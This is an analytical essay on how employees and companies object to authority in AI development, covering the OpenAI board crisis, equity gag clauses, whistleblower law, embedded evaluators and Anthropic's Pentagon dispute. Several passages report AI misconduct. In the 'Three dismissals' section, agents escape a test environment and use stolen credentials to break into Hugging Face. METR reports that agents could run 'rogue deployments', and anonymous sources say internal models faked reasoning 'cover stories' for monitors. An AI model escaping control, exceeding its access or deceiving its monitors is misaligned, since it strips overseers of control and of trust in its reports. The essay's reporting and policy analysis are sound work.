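The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX if Boeing's engineers had told it everything they knew. No American regulator had that power over a new AI model in 2023. At OpenAI, the people who could act on a serious objection were the non-profit board's directors, who had the right to dismiss the chief executive. Four of them dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023.

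### The board's secret preparations

The four were Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job.

In a podcast interview the following May, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly misinformed them about the company's safety processes. She also said that he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. The directors kept their plans secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine them if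 he found out.

Sutskever gave a similar reason under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and had sent it in a self-deleting email. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. In 2017, Sutskever had kept his doubts from Musk for a few weeks.

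The directors may well have been right that an open complaint would fail, but secrecy also weakened their case. Much of Sutskever's memo relied on material from one executive, Mira Murati, and he testified that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He could hardly have done so without alerting Altman.

OpenAI's board also stayed vague after voting to remove Sam Altman, when it no longer needed surprise. Employees asked what he had done and got no specific answer. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too, and Altman was chief executive again within five days. Besides loyalty, many employees had a financial reason to sign, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A letter that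 nearly everyone signs also puts pressure on those who haven't, so nobody can tell how many of the 700 privately agreed with the board.

Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the directors' examples. The findings are also compatible with much of what Toner said, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive who withholds information even when no single omission would justify dismissal.

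### What departing employees signed

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the documents OpenAI gave to departing employees. OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which vested over time. Employees would normally keep vested equity after leaving because they had already earned it, but OpenAI's documents set several conditions for keeping it.

OpenAI's equity documents required departing employees to sign a general release, a promise not to sue, within 60 days. If they didn't, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity. The release OpenAI then gave them also contained a non-disparagement clause with no time limit and a clause that barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Former employees who kept their equity could still have trouble selling it, because OpenAI was a private company, staff could sell mainly in sales it organised, and the documents let it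 decide who took part.

The secrecy clause made the rest of the agreement more effective. Outsiders might notice that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI, but they could not know that those employees had promised not to, and might take their silence for approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. *D*, the amount a speaker stands to lose in the earlier calculation, was therefore very large, and it was pay he had already earned.

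OpenAI backed down within a week of the first article. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that his signature was on documents from April 2023 that contained the provision. He could have signed them without reading them closely, as executives often do. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released them from non-disparagement obligations, unless the obligation was mutual.

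OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it would not have needed to if everyone who wanted to criticise the company had kept quiet to protect their equity.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

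They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through a person's vested pay.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Freedom for staff to discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

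The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide whether the channels had failed and whether the information concerned a risk. A mistaken employee could publish something that helps a competitor or a criminal, and nobody could take it back. The signatories partly met this objection. They said that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that the signatories would accept having to use an adequate anonymous process first if a company created one.

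### California's law and the federal bill

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from punishing a covered employee for certain disclosures or using a contract to prevent those disclosures.

A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of certain kinds of incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

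| Disclosure | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety engineer reports such a danger to California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Yes |
| The engineer reports it to a manager | Yes |
| The engineer reports it to a journalist or an outside evaluator | No |
| A contractor reports it to the Attorney General | No |
| An employee in the sales department reports it to the Attorney General | No |
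| The engineer reports a danger to 20 people | No, unless the company has also broken the Act |

Other laws may protect some of these people, especially if they report a crime. A non-disparagement agreement that forbids public criticism but allows reports to officials would not violate this part of SB 53, so the law meets only a small part of the first request in the Right to Warn letter.

The Act comes closer to the second. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to directors every quarter. In court, an employee must show that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. That rule helps in cases like Oppenheimer's, where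 the government had a second reason for what it did.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, set no threshold of 50 casualties, and stop companies from using contracts to remove the protection. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

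### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate. METR did so with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised to expand outside evaluators' access to OpenAI.

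About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep its promise on evaluators and preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They wrote that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

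The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, by Balesni's account, OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI told Wang that the problem was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for her work and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

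OpenAI responded that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information was not limited to their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

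These accounts conflict less than the two sides suggest. OpenAI could have both dismissed Korbak over communications with METR and believed that those communications broke its rules on information. METR's permission to see some internal records did not mean that Korbak could share anything he liked. But if talking to METR was his job, as he says, the company needed to have made the limits of that job clear.

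Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published the rule, the message or the date for any of the alleged violations, and METR declined to comment. An employer may have legal and privacy reasons not to publish accusations against former staff, but these would not have stopped OpenAI from giving the three the details privately, as Balesni asked. The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treated other employees who handled information in the same way. If they kept their jobs, the safety work would look more like the real reason for the dismissals, whereas if OpenAI also dismissed such people in unrelated departments, its explanation would look much stronger.

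SB 53 might not settle the matter either. It protects a covered employee who reports a qualifying danger to a manager or an official. METR is neither, so a conversation with its staff would not in itself be a protected disclosure.

A dismissal for vague reasons can make colleagues less candid even if it was fair. Employees who know only that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact for an unspecified breach have to guess what to avoid, and the safest guess is to say less to METR. If they knew the breach was copying a particular file, they could avoid copying files instead. In the example at the start, a speaker with a 0.03 chance of losing their funding spoke, while one with a 0.3 chance stayed silent. Vague reasons can raise the risk that employees see in speaking, so that some who would have spoken stay silent.

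The three researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR and three other evaluators.

### Who controls an evaluator's report

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies too, even when they take no money from them, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite them back. METR has been unusually open about this dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

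The companies had no right to approve the report, but METR wanted to keep good relations with them. It let any company leave the project silently before approving the release of its non-public information. It also contested redactions only for strong reasons, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

METR describes leaving out unflattering claims that it could not defend. This is usually good practice, but a report that omits weak criticisms and keeps weak compliments will be too favourable. Letting companies withdraw without anyone knowing has a similar effect, because readers cannot tell whether only four companies agreed to take part or a fifth left because it disliked METR's findings. METR's main conclusion was still one that no company would want to advertise, so dependence on the companies seems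 to have softened only the report's less important claims.

That autumn two companies offered evaluators closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. But the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

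OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo gave the terms of its own work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

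| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
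| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing learned from talking to employees, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. All three evaluators can tell readers when a company's restrictions affected their conclusions, which is probably the most valuable term in these agreements. Without it, a company could hide a bad result, because readers might think a silent evaluator had found nothing. An evaluator who can write "we asked for this and OpenAI refused" prevents that, although readers still have to judge whether the refusal was reasonable.

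Apollo's rule on conversations keeps office rumours out of a public report. But it also means that if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo about a serious doubt and nothing in the records confirms it, the public will hear of it only if the company agrees. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but the engineer's colleagues may then try to work out who talked.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee. In 2023 OpenAI's directors complained that they depended on the chief executive for information about safety. An unredacted report from outsiders would have given them another source.

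None of these evaluators can stay without the company's consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, which METR itself disclosed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027 and has not settled the details with OpenAI, so it will be finishing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI could withhold that access even though Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. Refusing payment does remove one source of pressure. In an Indian experiment, auditors reported pollution more accurately when the factories no longer chose and paid them.

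### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Gyges's argument implies that METR would avoid embarrassing Anthropic, but METR's first two reports after the October announcement only partly support this. Both were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

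METR also exposed a softened statement. In its public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Few readers would have guessed from "not yet" that the shortfall was about 1.5%, although the public wording was true and Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low.

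Readers had to take much of the rest on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though neither 1.3 times nor three times as fast would have surprised them. The redacted evidence matters because, with a range that wide, another expert who saw it might settle on a different number.

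### Why companies want confidentiality

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easy to accept, because a full description of how a model evaded its safeguards could show someone how to make another model do the same.

Safety is a better defence of commercial secrecy in this case than self-interest. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly to be safe should want those details kept secret. Even the Right to Warn signatories accepted that companies should protect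 trade secrets.

Confidentiality can also produce candour. Anthropic gave METR unreleased benchmark scores and time with its researchers, which Brinsa reports was more than METR had expected. A company that expected every document to become public would share fewer of them and write the rest more carefully.

The weakness in the companies' position is that the company under examination decides what is too sensitive to publish. General Groves had good reasons for secrecy about the atomic bomb, but the secrecy also helped him win arguments with scientists who knew less than he did. An independent body that could see the full evidence and rule on disputed redactions would protect real secrets without giving the company the final say. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does part of this job, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

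### Anonymous doubts and a signed letter

On 24 November 2026, more than two dozen anonymous sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

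Mills describes employees openly debating with their managers whether to release or even train such models, though they withheld their names from the public. The companies' leaders had also voiced concern publicly. Anthropic's head of alignment had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The sources added details that executives had left out, including that some internal models produced a false "cover story" of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

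Two dozen people cannot show how common these doubts are among thousands of employees, and those with the strongest doubts are the most likely to call a journalist. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also cannot judge whether a source worked on the models or only heard about them secondhand. In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. Transluce's report will not help much to settle the question because it cannot cover the kind of models at issue.

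Employees can also protect themselves by speaking in large numbers. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 staff at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Suppose the companies would dismiss three signatories of such a letter, however many people signed. Each signatory's chance of losing their job would be 30% if ten people signed, but 0.3% if 1,000 did. The companies would also find it much harder to dismiss everyone who agreed with the letter.

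The arithmetic works only if employers choose at random, and they are more likely to single out the organisers. The dismissed researchers' letter credits Wang with coining "pacing" to mean slowing development until safety catches up. No published evidence links this to her dismissal, but a colleague thinking of starting the next letter might still see a connection.

A group of a thousand can also agree on fewer things than a group of thirteen. The Right to Warn signatories criticised their own employers' contracts and asked for specific changes, and almost half of them signed anonymously. "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to act on the whole industry, which employees can support without accusing their own company. By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. The letter may have made that easier for him, or its signatories may have sensed that their employers were already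 moving the same way, in which case signing was never very risky.

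## AI companies' objections to governments: a California bill and a Pentagon contract

AI companies sometimes object to governments much more openly than their own staff object to the companies. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to California's politicians to criticise a bill on AI safety. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work. Both disputes left letters, emails and court filings from the time, so accounts of them depend less on memory than accounts of the Challenger call or the OpenAI founders' talks with Musk.

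### What the California bill required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have to adopt a safety plan and test each model enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance. The state could sue a developer for large penalties before anyone was harmed.

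Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood. It agreed that companies should have safety plans and be honest about them, but argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. When Anthropic first applied its own plan to a product, it found the plan full of ambiguities. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic wanted the state to let companies write their own plans, but to punish lies about them and to hold a company liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

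This argument was reasonable, and it also suited Anthropic. Liability after the event has a well-known weakness. A company with $20 billion can pay for at most a fifth of $100 billion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the harm would justify.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if only some were made. It stated its objections in full but, as is normal in bargaining, did not reveal which ones it would give up.

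### Half of what Anthropic asked for

The committee amended the bill in mid-August. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own version.

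| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another agency |
| End most lawsuits before any harm | Narrowed them a great deal, though the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report a safety incident | Kept a short deadline |
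| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Kept it broad |

In its last request, Anthropic used its own freedom to object to try to limit other people's. It wanted the bill to protect only direct employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it, because it feared that broader wording would encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets. The successor law, SB 53, also leaves contractors unprotected.

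Anthropic now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it said it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign. This may have accurately reflected its doubts. But when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it wrote of "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That was harsher than anything in its August letter, where it had welcomed the removal of most of those mandates. Either Anthropic had softened its remaining objections in the 2024 letter, or its 2025 criticism referred to the original bill.

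### OpenAI's letter and its former employees' reply

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that biological, nuclear and similar risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. It also argued that different rules in each state would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's response that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener was nearly right. OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans, but did not explain what was wrong with the plans themselves.

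William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), which accused the company of bad faith. They wrote that Altman had called for regulation in front of Congress but opposed it once "actual regulation is on the table". OpenAI had already promised voluntarily to do most of what the bill required. They dismissed the fear of an exodus because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed with this "mischaracterization" of its position.

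A company can sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted that government should regulate AI but called the bill's requirements premature. Anthropic, like OpenAI, believed that federal rules would be better in theory, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. OpenAI's letter did not discuss what should happen if Congress did nothing.

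One way to test such a company is to ask which binding rules it would accept. Anthropic had answered in seven pages. OpenAI listed three federal bills it supported, which would give Congress's backing to a safety institute, widen access to research computing and pay for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of the bills required anything of developers. OpenAI could have answered the charge of insincerity by writing that it would support SB 1047's requirements, or a named part of them, in a federal law. Because it didn't, a legislator could not tell whether OpenAI objected to the rules or only to California making them.

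The evidence does not show that OpenAI was lying, but its letter is weak evidence that its objections were sincere, because a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have sent the same one.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

OpenAI had faced a similar charge over the European Union's AI Act. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category with stricter duties. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then that it had no plans to leave. The public learned of the 2022 paper in June 2023, when TIME reported on documents it had obtained from the European Commission.

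These positions are compatible, because GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted governments to license, and a general-purpose model is not dangerous in every use. OpenAI also did not withhold its objection from the officials working on the law, since it sent them the paper. But the public heard the call for regulation and not the objection. Critics had to wait nine months to answer the European paper, whereas Saunders and Kokotajlo answered the California letter in a day.

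### The veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous in sensitive uses. He rejected OpenAI's central argument that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI.

Neither company had emphasised the reason Newsom gave. Anthropic had praised the bill's focus on expensive models because it spared smaller firms. The companies' letters and the members of Congress who urged a veto may still have influenced him. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had thanked the legislature for its amendments but saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. A veto message gives the reasons a governor wants to defend in public, so it cannot show how much the lobbying mattered.

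Objecting did little harm to either company. OpenAI suffered some embarrassing publicity, and Anthropic got half of what it wanted. California was not an important customer that could cancel a contract, and Wiener had a reason to invite objections because he needed to reassure other legislators that the industry could accept his bill.

### Two limits on military use

Anthropic had more to lose with the Pentagon. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's contract terms had always ruled out using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without a human decision. But it had only the contract to enforce these limits, since it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping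 it.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

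Between December and March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wrote with "tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise, and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

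Amodei used a polite tone but did not weaken his objection. He was harsher in an internal memo that leaked in March, where he described much of what the Pentagon and OpenAI were saying about the dispute as "just straight up lies". But he wrote the memo after the break, so it does not show that his earlier politeness was insincere.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 PM on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The first threat implied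 that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the military needed it.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. More than ten agencies soon began removing or suspending Claude. The formal designation came on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

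Michael had explained the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

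The Pentagon withheld its objection that Claude was insecure or open to tampering. Hegseth did not raise it at the meeting on 24 February, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Judge Lin found that the assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if officials had asked. Either the officials sincerely feared sabotage and lost the chance to find out whether it was possible, or the memo was a pretext.

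### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's better argument was about authority. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces operate, "not unelected tech executives". Congress makes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts enforce them. A supplier that forbids a lawful use adds a rule that no voter approved. If every supplier did this, a commander would have to remember which uses each one prohibited. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. That would be alarming during an attack. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its two limits.

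The argument is weaker against the limit on autonomous weapons than against the one on surveillance. A manufacturer that says its product is unfit for a use is giving technical advice, as Thiokol's engineers did when they recommended against launching in the cold. NASA had the authority to decide whether to launch, but that did not oblige Thiokol to certify its motor at every temperature. Anthropic's view that surveillance law had fallen behind technology is mostly a political judgement, and the usual remedy is to persuade Congress.

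Even so, a company can decline to sell something for political reasons. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The argument about authority justifies choosing another supplier, but it doesn't justify making a company that sells parts to the navy stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### Two courts, two answers

The government relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

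| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She pointed out that the government had been content to work under the same limits for two years and that the private talks had stayed respectful. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the disagreement. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking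 publicly.

The record partly supports that reply. Hegseth's ultimatum required Anthropic to accept the clause, not to stop giving interviews. In an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Washington judges also named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus. But a customer would normally respond to a refusal alone by ending the contract. The public insults and the ban on unrelated business are easier to explain as a warning to others, which is how Lin saw them.

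The Washington court gave much more weight to the government's judgement. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one of the two judges who later formed the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box". In September the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

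The same is true of its competitors' models, but only Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's trust, partly because of its objections. If the ruling stands, a supplier that admits its reluctance gives the government evidence against itself, which an equally reluctant supplier can avoid by saying nothing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that they would probably agree to a rehearing, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

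At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had a ruling against the wider ban but was still shut out of Pentagon work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the military was replacing Claude on its classified systems. Other parts of the government were less wary. By April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it, according to news reports cited by Lin.

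### Why Anthropic could refuse

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told the court that the government's full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, which is at least twenty times the contract's annual value. Anthropic's other customers gave it a good outside option if the Pentagon simply refused to buy, but they protected it much less against a government that could also frighten those customers. More than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

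Courts reduced that risk, as Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. A Thiokol engineer who defied his managers on the night of the launch could not have asked a judge to intervene, and neither could Brockman and Sutskever when Musk stopped paying. But Anthropic could not have counted on winning, and the court in Washington refused it the same help two weeks later.

Public commitments probably made it harder for either side to give in. Anthropic had told its users, staff and investors what Claude was not for, and in January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If he had dropped the limits in February, the reversal would have been obvious. Hegseth had likewise committed himself with his January order. Baruch had found in 1946 that a negotiator who publicly calls a point vital has trouble conceding it later. Such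 commitments make an objection more likely to survive pressure, but they also make compromise less likely.

Anthropic's refusal was also more believable than the companies' complaints about SB 1047, because it cost money. Michael accused the company of using the talks for public relations, and the government's lawyers pointed to its growing revenue in the spring, which could suggest that standing up to the Pentagon was good advertising. But that growth came after Lin had suspended the measures, and Amodei could not have known she would when he refused.

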